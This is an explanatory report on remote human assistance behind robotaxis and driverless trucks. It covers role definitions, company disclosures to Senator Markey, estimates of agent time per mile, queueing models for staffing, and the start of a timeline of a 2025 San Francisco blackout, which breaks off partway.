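# Remote human assistance behind autonomous systems: how much there is, what it costs and why systems may ask for too little

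## What work do people do behind a system that is called autonomous?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a taxi with no driver, a robot arm that packs parcels, or a chatbot that answers customers. Many such systems still depend on people the customer never meets. Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from self-driving vehicles, because engineers and regulators have argued about it longest there, where somebody has to say who is driving.

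A driverless car may need a worker's help at roadworks if new lane markings lead onto the shoulder, where traffic rules normally forbid it to drive. The software sends camera and sensor data to an office, where a worker looks at the scene and confirms that the car may go on. The car then steers itself around the roadworks. AutoVision News, in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, took this example from a guide by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

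That worker does live work, which means answering while the machine waits or is at least still on the job. Before the car ever drives, other people draw boxes around pedestrians in thousands of images so that software can learn to recognise pedestrians. This is data labour, the human work that produces, labels, ranks or checks the data from which AI systems learn. A labeller can leave a hard image until tomorrow, but the worker helping the car at the roadworks can't put off answering. Other people review what happened afterwards. Aurora (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that it records its sessions of remote help and reviews them to improve its product. Live work can also supply data for training. Motional, a robotaxi developer that answered the same enquiry, wrote that route plans its staff review during live sessions can become training data, so the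 same review may help a car now and help train later software.

### Who calls whom, and how much time there is

Under continuous supervision, a person watches the machine all the time and has to notice trouble without being alerted. Safety drivers in test cars do this, as do remote workers with a video feed and an emergency stop button. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, distinguishes this role by the supervisor's duty to step in even if the vehicle never asks for help. The supervisor may have only a second or two to act, and is responsible for acting in that time.

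In remote assistance, the vehicle's software initiates contact by sending a request. A person at a distance replies with information, approval or a suggested path, and the vehicle acts on the reply. A typical question is "Is that traffic light red?" The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes from remote assistance any immediate safety-critical intervention and the whole "dynamic driving task", meaning the moment-by-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and responding to the road. An interviewee told Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking*, that companies expect agents to answer within a couple of seconds. Safety is not supposed to depend on that speed, because the vehicle is either stopped or still driving itself while it waits. People disagree about who is responsible for a wrong reply.

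In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person at a distance directly controls the steering, braking or acceleration. BSI adds that the remote driver has authority to overrule the automated system. The remote driver carries a driver's responsibility, and the delay in the video link shortens the time that traffic allows for reacting. Tesla permits remote driving at low speed as a last resort, for instance to move a robotaxi out of an awkward position. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues that a developer should choose between remote assistance and remote driving based first on which situations its vehicle cannot manage alone, and only then on which method is easier to build.

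On-site rescue begins when a remote agent, a passenger or the police report that a vehicle needs somebody beside it. The response time is however long the rescuer takes to drive there. Kaplan and colleagues found that "field support agents", many of them former safety drivers, deal with everything from flat tyres to crashes. Koopman mentions a more trivial task, in which gig workers come to close a door that a passenger left open.

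One incident can pass through several of these stages. Escalation means passing a decision from a machine to a person, or from a junior worker to a senior one. This also happens in warehouses. A worker marks on a screen where a robot should grip a box, and if that fails, a colleague walks over and picks the box up.

Job titles reveal little about what these people do. Zoox employs "TeleGuidance tacticians", while Motional told the senator that it has no remote assistance operators and then described its "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents. The drafters of United Nations vehicle rules also had trouble with terminology. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were never meant to differ. This report uses "remote agent" for anyone who answers a machine's requests from a distance, whatever the employer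 calls the job.

### Why "how often do humans help?" has several correct answers

A request is a machine's call for human help, whether or not a person answers it. An intervention is a human input that changes what the machine does. Requests can far outnumber interventions. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, wrote that its software resolves most of its own requests before an agent replies, and an agent who does reply may only confirm what the car was about to do.

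Handling time is the time a worker spends on one request, from opening it to closing it, not counting any wait in the queue. Vehicles per agent is the number of vehicles in service at a given moment divided by the number of remote agents on duty at the same moment.

A hypothetical example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that 100 robotaxis drive 1,200 miles in an hour and complete 200 trips. They send 120 requests. The software resolves 80 by itself, agents answer the other 40, and 10 of the answers change what a car does. The average handling time is 30 seconds, and five agents are on duty.

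| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests | One every 10 miles |
| Requests that a person answers | One every 30 miles |
| Interventions | One every 120 miles |
| Trips with a human answer, at one answer per trip | One in five |
| Human handling time as a share of vehicle time | One third of one percent |
| Vehicles per agent | 20 |

All six figures are true of the same fleet in the same hour. A critic could say that a person helped with one in five rides, while the company could say that its cars ran without human help more than 99 percent of the time. None of the figures covers field crews, or the agent who reminds a passenger about a seat belt through the cabin loudspeaker. Vehicles per agent is the least informative measure of how often people help, because it includes staff whom the company keeps idle in case many cars request help at once. In the example, the five agents are busy for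 a total of 20 minutes out of their combined 300.

The count also depends on the escalation threshold, a design choice that sets the level of estimated risk or doubt above which a system asks a person for help. Under-escalation means not asking when the expected benefit to everyone affected exceeds the full cost of asking. Over-escalation means asking when the full cost exceeds that benefit. A low request rate alone does not show whether a system is very capable or has too high a threshold.

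If nobody answers, or no answer helps, and the vehicle cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a safe state and usually a stop. AVSC (2023) presents remote assistance as a complement to this fallback, because the software can bring the vehicle to a safe state unaided and a person then helps it get going again. A car that has stopped safely for its passengers may still put others at risk, for example by blocking an ambulance.

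### Why automation leaves such work behind

A few common driving situations, such as keeping to a lane or stopping at a light, account for nearly all the miles driven. The rest involve a long tail of rare situations, such as wet concrete among unfamiliar cones or a police officer waving traffic through a red signal. Each of these may almost never occur, but there are so many that a large fleet encounters one or another all the time. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) argues that there are too many such cases to train on them all, so remote agents handle the ones that training doesn't cover.

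The problems that remote agents handle change as the cars improve. In 2022, most of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but these fell to a small share once the cars got better at changing lanes. Motional gave proportions but no totals, so these figures don't show whether its agents have less to do.

The classic account of the work that automation leaves to people is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and people are badly placed to do either. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even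 a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and operators need them when something unusual has gone wrong. They also need to understand the current state of the process, which takes time. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it. Bainbridge concluded that, ironically, the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the most investment in training that person.

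Remote assistance looks in part like an answer to Bainbridge. Nobody has to stare at a quiet screen, because the request works as an alarm. She recommended automatic alarms, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, which is close to what a minimal risk condition provides. But she also asked who notices when the alarm itself fails, and a vehicle that misreads a scene with full confidence sends no request. Agents also still need time to understand a scene they haven't been watching. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, estimates that the ten seconds often quoted for a handover might be enough on an empty highway, but that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute in a chaotic scene. An agent on call can therefore help a car that has already stopped, but may be too slow to prevent a crash.

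In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied people in the United States and India who did small paid tasks through online platforms, such as tagging a photograph or checking a piece of text. They argued that the "last mile" of automation, the work that software can't yet do, keeps changing. Once software can do one task well, firms try it on a harder one, and people handle the new exceptions until the software improves. Whole lines of work appear and disappear this way. Customers, and often engineers, don't see the workers because they reach them only through a software interface.

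Bainbridge explains why a machine still leaves some work for people, and Gray and Suri explain why that work changes with the next machine. None of them showed that the amount of work stays constant, so the human time needed per mile of robotaxi travel could well fall every year without contradicting either the paper or the book. Kaplan and colleagues interviewed thirteen specialists and described how a taxi driver's duties had been divided among other workers: service technicians do the cleaning, remote agents answer riders' questions, and field crews handle crashes. They expected remote assistance to persist, with each agent covering more vehicles, but made no claim about the number of jobs.

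### Driver or adviser?

The industry says that the vehicle remains the only driver, and that agents offer advice while the software decides what to do with it. Aurora wrote that its trucks act on a suggestion only if and when they can do so safely, and that a truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. The French transport directorate DGITM (2024) cites a similar rule in European law, under which a remote operator "shall not drive" and the automated system keeps the driving task.

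Koopman thinks this misdescribes the job. Agents may have to interpret a police officer's hand signals, judge whether a shape in the road is a person, or decide whether a car can safely move after a collision. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he argues that what matters is whether an agent's decision can hurt somebody, not whether the agent has a steering wheel. He cites a January 2024 case in which a Waymo car entered a junction on red after an agent's mistaken instruction. A moped rider with a green light fell, but nobody reported an injury. In his 2025 essay, he proposed that all remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving.

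He has since called "driver or assistant?" the wrong question and proposed six roles instead. People can perform each role on site or remotely, and one person may hold several.

| Koopman's role | What the person does | What sets the work going |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Controls at least one part of the motion continuously | The person has control throughout |
| Supervisor | Watches and steps in | The person notices danger |
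| Decider | Settles a specific question or approves a plan | The vehicle sends a request |
| Responder | Sorts out an open-ended problem, such as a crash | An incident |
| Standby | Stays ready to take up another role | A dispatcher or software assigns a task |
| Maintainer | Charges, repairs and diagnoses | A schedule or a fault warning |

The industry's term "remote assistance" covers the decider's work and much of the responder's. Koopman has the stronger argument, which is that deciders can affect safety. Software can check a suggested path against its own sensor data and refuse it if a cyclist appears, but it has far less to check against when a person is telling it what the sensors have detected. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes such a case, in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from an agent and illegally passed a school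 bus with its stop sign out. Waymo says its cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard. This tends to support Koopman's argument, because the safeguard is useful only if the agent's answer can change what the car does.

On liability, the two sides agree more than their language suggests. Koopman would rather hold the manufacturer responsible when its software accepts bad advice, and the claim that the vehicle is the only driver should lead to the same conclusion. In 2023 he welcomed the AVSC guide, telling AutoVision News that it left full responsibility for safe operation with the vehicle. But he objects to excusing everyone on the grounds that the vehicle is responsible, because a computer is not a legal person and cannot owe anybody a duty of care. He also warns against making a poorly paid agent take the blame for a badly designed system.

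In Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, an interviewee said that American courts would traditionally treat an employee who drives remotely as a human driver and hold the employer liable for negligence, but that statutes naming the automated system as the driver leave the legal status of remote assistance unclear. California's 2026 rules set licence and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

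## How much human help do robotaxis use?

Robotaxi companies don't disclose how often their cars request help from remote agents. But in February 2026 Waymo disclosed how many agents it had on duty, how many trips its cars made and how far they drove. These figures imply that it had at most about 106 seconds of agent time available per trip. The agents spent less than that helping cars, but nobody outside Waymo knows how much less.

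### One request from start to finish

In a letter to Senator Markey dated 17 February 2026, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that a car requests human help when its software identifies an ambiguous situation. The request may be about how to get around an obstacle, or just whether the cabin is empty and clean.

Waymo's assignment software then looks for a free agent in a shared pool. Agents must pass a separate test for each kind of request before the software assigns it to them. Crashes go to the Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the United States who talk to the police and the passenger, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require.

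After a car asks a remote agent for help, its software keeps working on the question and usually resolves it before the agent replies. These requests can still take some staff time, because the agent may already have begun to study the scene. For certain questions, the car waits for a person. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services in the state, that cars asking about a dark traffic light stay put until an agent confirms that they may go. Agents usually reply promptly, but their replies were often late during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

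If the agent finishes first, the car receives information or a suggested path. McNamara put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", which includes transmission both ways and the agent's reading and typing. He gave no worst case, and a small number of waits could be very long even with an average of a few seconds.

The software then follows, delays or refuses the advice. In one video Waymo published, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent suggested that it rejoin the road, and it did. After helping one car, the agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

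Motional's cars take a more cautious approach, usually stopping or slowing to a crawl before they request help. They send a proposed plan with the request, and the agent can approve it or offer another. If traffic blocks the lane at a pickup point, for example, the agent may suggest two lane changes in a row so that the car doesn't have to wait for the lane to clear.

Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car may in effect drop to Level 2 automation for "a few tens of seconds" while it asks for help, and then return to Level 4. At Level 2 a human driver has to supervise throughout, while at Level 4 the system drives within set limits and needs no human to take over. The Level 2 label fits the job poorly, because a Level 2 driver must be able to brake at once, which a Waymo agent cannot do. His estimate of the duration is still useful, since tens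 of seconds per request would mean far more work than the few seconds Waymo describes.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. In one of 14 questions, he asked how many remote assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip, and in what share of sessions the human input changed the vehicle's plan. His office, which also sent follow-up enquiries, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

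Waymo has the numbers, because it counts requests by city, time of day and mileage to plan its staffing. It called them trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the number of requests is not material to understanding how well its software performs, since the software resolves most of them alone. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because rivals could hardly learn much from a count that revealed so little about the software. However, Markey had also asked how often people changed the plan, which would reveal more.

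May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, objected that its rate changes quickly and that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead. This is a fair objection to publishing a number alone, but a company could address it by publishing its definition with its count. Nuro, which supplies self-driving software to other firms, cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies", and neither Zoox nor Motional gave a rate.

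According to Motional, requests about unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by early 2026. These percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell. Suppose Motional had 100 requests in some period of 2022, 90 about obstacles and ten about other things. If the other requests stayed at ten, the total would now be about 11, a fall of almost nine tenths. If the total stayed at 100, the other requests would have grown from ten to 94. Better lane changing makes some decline in the total plausible.

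The companies disclosed more about who the agents are and what they can do. The table combines information from their letters with figures they later gave Markey's office. Latency here means the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the agent.

| Company | Where agents work | Driving licence | One-way latency, in milliseconds | Can agents drive remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
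| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | U.S. | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | U.S. | 100–140; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | U.S., with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | U.S. | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | U.S., held for at least three years | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | U.S. or Philippine | 150 from the U.S., 250 from abroad | No, apart from an unused tool for 2 mph moves |
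| Zoox | United States | U.S. | 333 at worst | No |

Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in two Philippine cities, through outside vendors. They need a Philippine licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American traffic rules. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules, retests all its agents every six months and keeps the hardest cases for its American staff. Comparing the error rates of the American and Philippine centres on the same kinds of request would settle the dispute, but Waymo has not published such a comparison.

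### Why latency matters more for some kinds of help

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for the longer delay on its overseas connections. Waymo had argued that latency depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance, noting that its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The senator's staff replied that overseas latency is still two thirds higher than domestic latency.

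Both statements are correct, but the difference is only a tenth of a second each way. A car at 25 mph covers less than four feet in that time, but more than 180 feet if the agent takes five seconds to reply. The agent's view of the scene therefore becomes outdated mainly because people need time to read and decide, and moving every agent to the United States would hardly change that. The car has to guard against outdated advice, either by standing still or by checking the advice against the current scene. Waymo says its cars do check, though the school bus case in Markey's report suggests that this doesn't always work.

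In remote driving, by contrast, the delay affects every steering correction. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of even 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that neither research nor federal standards have set a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla is the only company that lets its agents drive, so its missing latency figure is the most significant gap in the table.

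Before taking direct control of a car, Tesla's agents try milder measures, such as rebooting a system, changing the destination or nudging the car a short way forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, an agent may request control while the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and the car's software has to allow it. The software then caps the speed at 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels about four and a half feet during a 300-millisecond delay, which is tolerable on an empty street but not beside a pedestrian. Tesla argues that without remote control, the car would have to wait for a first responder or a company employee.

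Waymo has built something similar for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of traffic. Because a person starts the movement at a chosen angle, this comes close to remote driving, though Waymo doesn't call it that. Tesla's nudge is a similar borderline case. Waymo wrote that it had never used the tool outside training.

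### What Waymo's staffing implies

Waymo disclosed in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. Its roughly 3,000 vehicles were then driving more than four million miles and providing more than 400,000 rides a week. That works out to about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles, and about one hour of agent duty for every 340 miles or 34 rides.

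| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours on duty per week | 70 × 168 | 11,760 |
| Agent time per trip | 11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 trips | 106 seconds |
| Agent time per mile | 11,760 hours ÷ 4,000,000 miles | 10.6 seconds |
| Vehicles in the fleet per agent on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | 43 |

The times per trip and per mile are upper limits because they are calculated as if every agent were busy for the whole shift. Agents also wait between requests and take breaks. At May Mobility, breaks total 80 minutes in a working day of eight and a quarter hours, or about a sixth. Waymo's count of 70 agents may or may not include people on a break. Some of the agents' work, such as checking cabins or arranging a tow truck, has little to do with driving. The actual numbers of trips and miles were also somewhat higher than the round figures, so the time available for each was lower.

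The ceiling applies only to remote assistance agents, not to the support staff who talk to riders, the field crews who fetch stranded cars, or the mechanics and cleaners. Waymo described its remote assistance agents as a small part of the staff behind its fleet.

The figure of 43 vehicles per agent is even rougher, because the 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including cars that are charging, in for repair or parked. Four million miles a week is about 1,330 miles per car. If a car in service averages 12 mph, counting stops and waits, it needs 111 of the week's 168 hours to cover that distance. On average, about 2,000 cars would then be in service at once, or 28 per agent. At 20 mph, there would be 17 per agent. The number of agents probably also varies over the day, and not all 70 can answer every call, because each agent takes only the kinds of request they have certified for.

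Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the ratio of agents to cars as hard evidence that the software handles the vast majority of situations without human help. The ratio does rule out people secretly driving the cars, because 70 people can't steer 2,000 cars at once. It is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help. If an answer takes an agent ten seconds, 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile is enough for roughly one answer every mile. At 30 seconds per answer, which is closer to Koopman's estimate, it is enough for one every three miles. Waymo's agents presumably answer far fewer requests than this, but its staffing figures alone don't exclude such a high rate.

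### How Cruise's figures from 2023 compare

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, released the kind of figures that Waymo withholds, but only after halting its driverless service in October 2023. In November, it told CNBC that its cars had requested help every four to five miles and that agents were helping a car during 2 to 4 percent of its time on the road. It also said it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car.

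One assistant per 15 cars is compatible with 1.5 workers per car because the first figure covers only the assistants on duty at one moment, while the second covers all operations staff across all shifts. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. One seat per 15 to 20 cars therefore means 0.21 to 0.28 remote assistants on the payroll per car, even if the cars run day and night. Remote assistants would then make up between a seventh and a fifth of the 1.5 workers, with the rest in jobs such as cleaning, charging and rescuing cars. By similar arithmetic, Waymo would need about 300 agents on its payroll to keep 70 on duty, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

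Cruise's other figures are also consistent with each other. At an average of 12 mph, a car that requests help every four to five miles does so every 20 to 25 minutes. If help takes up 2 to 4 percent of that time, a session lasts between 24 seconds and a minute. An agent with 15 cars that each need help 2 percent of the time is busy for 30 percent of a shift, and an agent with 20 cars that each need it 4 percent of the time is busy for 80 percent. The actual share of the shift was probably between these, which would have left agents some spare time for when several cars called at once.

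Putting the two companies side by side requires the same assumption about speed.

| At an average of 12 mph | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | One every 4–5 miles | Not disclosed |
| Share of service time in which an agent is helping | 2–4% | At most about 3.5% |
| Cars in service per agent | 15–20 | About 28 |
| Agent time on duty per mile | 15–20 seconds | 10.6 seconds |

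Waymo had roughly half to 70 percent as much agent time on duty per mile as Cruise. Its cars probably needed less help, given more than two further years of development, but the difference in staffing doesn't prove it. Waymo's ceiling overlaps with the help that Cruise's cars actually received. A large pool of agents can also stay busier than a small one without longer queues, so Waymo could have reduced idle time without reducing help at all. McNamara wrote that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but he didn't say from what level or over what period.

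### What the figures from late 2026 add

Waymo has grown considerably since February. It had nearly 4,000 cars in August (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) added up Bloomberg's city-by-city count in September and found at least 3,800. The forecasting service FutureSearch reported that the cars were driving six million miles a week by 24 November. A few days earlier, a Waymo spokesperson had said they were making over half a million trips a week. Herger's estimate of about four million trips a month is nearly twice that rate. It assumes that cars everywhere carry as many passengers as those around San Francisco, which is unlikely in cities where the service has just started.

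Waymo has not updated its published number of agents to match. If it still had 70 on duty, the ceiling would have fallen to about seven seconds per mile and 85 seconds per trip. If it had hired in step with its mileage, it would have 105 on duty and the ceiling per mile would be unchanged. Waymo expects its need for help to grow more slowly than its mileage, which would put the number of agents between 70 and 105, but it has a strong interest in that forecast coming true.

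California has the closest thing to an independent count. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires reports of "stoppage events", in which a vehicle has stopped and isn't moving when it should be. In its January filing, Waymo gave the full definition as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used the commission's data to count 161,824 "remote assistance stops" by Waymo cars in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles.

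These stops are probably what the commission calls stoppage events. If so, the count omits every request that an agent or the software resolved within two minutes, which must be nearly all of them if the average answer takes seconds. The difference between one stop every 206 miles and Cruise's one request every four to five miles therefore doesn't show a fortyfold improvement. The count may also include cars that would have started moving again without help. Waymo has told the commission that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the help was necessary.

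Even if an agent worked on each stop for five minutes, the stops would take up about 1.5 seconds of agent time per mile, a small part of February's ceiling of 10.6 seconds. Unless long stops were far more common outside California, agents must have spent the rest of their time on short requests, other duties and waiting.

Hubbard's figures also show why it matters whether stops are counted per ride or per mile. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's California mileage rose by 18 percent while its rides fell by 3 percent, because the cars drove much further without passengers. Stops stayed flat at 4.9 per 1,000 miles but rose from about 3.3 to 4.0 per 100 rides. The cars had become no worse at driving, but each paying ride had to cover the cost of more help. Nearly 48 percent of the miles had no rider aboard, so if help is spread evenly over the miles, almost half of the agent time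 calculated per ride is spent on empty cars.

A flat rate over two quarters doesn't refute Waymo's statement that requests per mile are falling. Short requests could decline while long stops hold steady. Waymo was also returning to freeways and expanding its service area, which may have put the cars on less familiar roads.

### Chinese robotaxis and driverless trucks

In China, the ratio of people to vehicles long reflected regulation. Human Progress reports that the authorities used to require roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly for traffic safety and partly because taxi drivers' jobs were politically sensitive, and that they have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, each hour of driving comes with 20 minutes of staff time, almost ten times Waymo's ceiling at 12 mph. The ratio doesn't show how much help the cars needed, because the rule applied regardless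 of how good the software was, and the required operators may have had little to do.

Help time per hour of driving would be a fairer measure than help time per mile for comparing driverless trucks with robotaxis, because trucks on freeways cover each mile faster. A truck at 60 mph covers a mile in one minute, while a robotaxi averaging 12 mph takes five. If both needed help for 3 percent of their driving time, the truck would use less than two seconds of help per mile and the robotaxi would use nine.

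Aurora gave no number of specialists on duty, trucks in service or miles driven, so its disclosures don't allow even the rough upper limit on human help that Waymo's do. Its letter says that specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days at a time, to cover its trucks around the clock, and that some of them used to ride in the trucks as commercially licensed operators.

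## How many remote staff does a fleet need, and what happens when every vehicle calls at once?

A company needs enough remote agents on duty to keep cars from waiting in the road, but if it has too many, it pays people to sit idle. Call centres have long faced the same choice, and the queueing theory they use also works for robotaxis, as long as the cars call independently of one another. That condition failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to call for the same reason on the same evening, and the agents couldn't keep up.

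### Staffing as a queue

The calculation starts from the offered load, *a*, which is the request rate multiplied by the mean handling time. This is the average number of agents who would be busy if no request had to wait. Suppose each vehicle in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 sends one request every two hours, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The fleet then sends 500 requests an hour, which take 15,000 seconds, or about 4.2 hours, of agent time, so on average about 4.2 agents are busy.

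Five agents would still be too few, because requests bunch together by chance. If the vehicles call independently and an agent is always free, the number of requests in progress varies around *a* with a standard deviation of about √*a*. The square-root rule therefore sets the number of agents at about *a* + β√*a*, where β is a safety margin the company chooses. With β = 2, the fleet of 1,000 needs 4.2 + 4.1 agents, which rounds up to nine. About 3 percent of requests would then arrive when every agent is busy, according to the Erlang C formula, the standard one for call centres.

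| Vehicles | Offered load *a* | Margin 2√*a* | Agents | Vehicles per agent | Time an agent is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 9 | 111 | 46% |
| 3,000 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 20 | 150 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 125 | 22.4 | 148 | 203 | 84% |

The margin grows more slowly than the load, so a fleet three times as large needs little more than twice the staff. But the savings shrink as the fleet grows. Each vehicle uses 30 seconds of agent time every two hours, so one agent can cover at most 240 vehicles, however large the fleet. Waymo had about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles in February 2026, so it either needed more help per vehicle than this invented fleet or kept more people in reserve.

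The savings also depend on any agent being able to take any request. Three separate fleets of 1,000 vehicles would need 27 agents in total, while a single fleet of 3,000 would need 20. A company loses some of the savings whenever it reserves agents for one city or one kind of problem.

Sharing staff saves much less if a single request lasts for a whole trip. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated Dutch trucks that a remote driver controls from departure to arrival. The driver can switch to another truck only while the first is loading or unloading. Avoiding all delay took up to 0.6 remote drivers per truck, and 0.4 were enough in some cases if small delays were acceptable. Those ratios would still cut driving labour by 40 to 60 percent, but they require far more staff than one person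 per 100 vehicles.

### When requests arrive together

The square-root rule fails when many requests have the same cause. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 vehicles in the hypothetical fleet call at the same moment. Twenty agents can answer 40 requests a minute, so they need 7.5 minutes to clear the queue even if no other vehicle calls. The usual requests occupy 12.5 agents on average, so if those keep coming, only 7.5 agents are left for the backlog, and clearing it takes about 20 minutes.

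A power cut is worse than a single burst of calls, because a car that gets through one dark junction soon reaches another. Suppose each of the 300 cars drives for five minutes after an answer and then calls again. The 7.5 spare agents can answer 15 of these calls a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 20 minutes and stands still for 15 of them.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) mathematically analyses a system in which requests arrive in batches, each from one car. When the car approaches an uncertain situation, it sends its data to a remote centre, where software simulates many ways the scene might develop. A crowd of remote operators then chooses a path for each simulated scene, so the car has an answer by the time it gets there. A single call can therefore require hundreds of people at once. The queue would look much the same if the batch came from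 hundreds of cars with one question each.

Daw and his co-authors found that the number of operators must grow in direct proportion to batch size, but more slowly than the number of batches per hour. For a simple version of the model, their formulas imply that batches of *n* tasks multiply the safety margin by √((*n* + 1)/2). If the invented fleet's load of 12.5 came in batches of ten, the margin would rise from 7.1 agents to 16.6, and the fleet would need 30 agents instead of 20. They warn that this approximation may fail when batches are rare, and they show that a manager who treats batches as a faster stream of single requests will always hire too few people.

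The paper applies the full model to a fleet of New York taxis that each drive 70,000 miles a year. Each task takes an average of one minute, and the centre is allowed to reach capacity only one thousandth of the time. The rate of calls comes from Cruise's 2018 test record, which had one disengagement every 5,205 miles. A disengagement is when the software hands over control or the safety driver takes it. Fleets of 1,000 or more taxis needed no more operators than taxis, even with batches of around 500 tasks.

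This result depends on calls being very rare. Cruise said its driverless cars requested help every four to five miles in 2023, about a thousand times as often as the paper assumed. At that rate, 1,000 taxis would keep well over 3,000 people busy during the evening shift, even with tasks in batches of 100. If each call only required answering a single question, fewer than 50 people would be enough.

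Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, imagined a more extreme case, a future in which all American driving is automated and the authorities close a whole city's roads to the software, for example by marking them as closed on its digital maps. He based this on Boston in 2013, where the governor asked residents to stay indoors during the hunt for the marathon bombers. In a car without a steering wheel, a passenger who still wanted to travel would have to ask for a remote driver.

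Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States in normal times. He used the Erlang C formula and assumed that each vehicle needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours of driving. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at an average moment. If all of them needed a remote operator at once, there would be nearly eight vehicles for every operator in the country.

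The estimate for normal times is probably far too low for today's technology, because the 397 hours also come from disengagements in 2018 tests, in this case Waymo's. Goodall estimates that about 12 million vehicles are on American roads at any moment. If they needed help for 2 to 4 percent of their driving time, as Cruise's cars did in 2023, they would keep 240,000 to 480,000 agents busy, which is still too few to drive all 12 million at once.

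### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes they first wait for an agent's confirmation. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the blackout, that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

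On 20 December, a fire at a PG&E substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of the city. The timeline below draws on Waymo's CPUC filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also gives the views of the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
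| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
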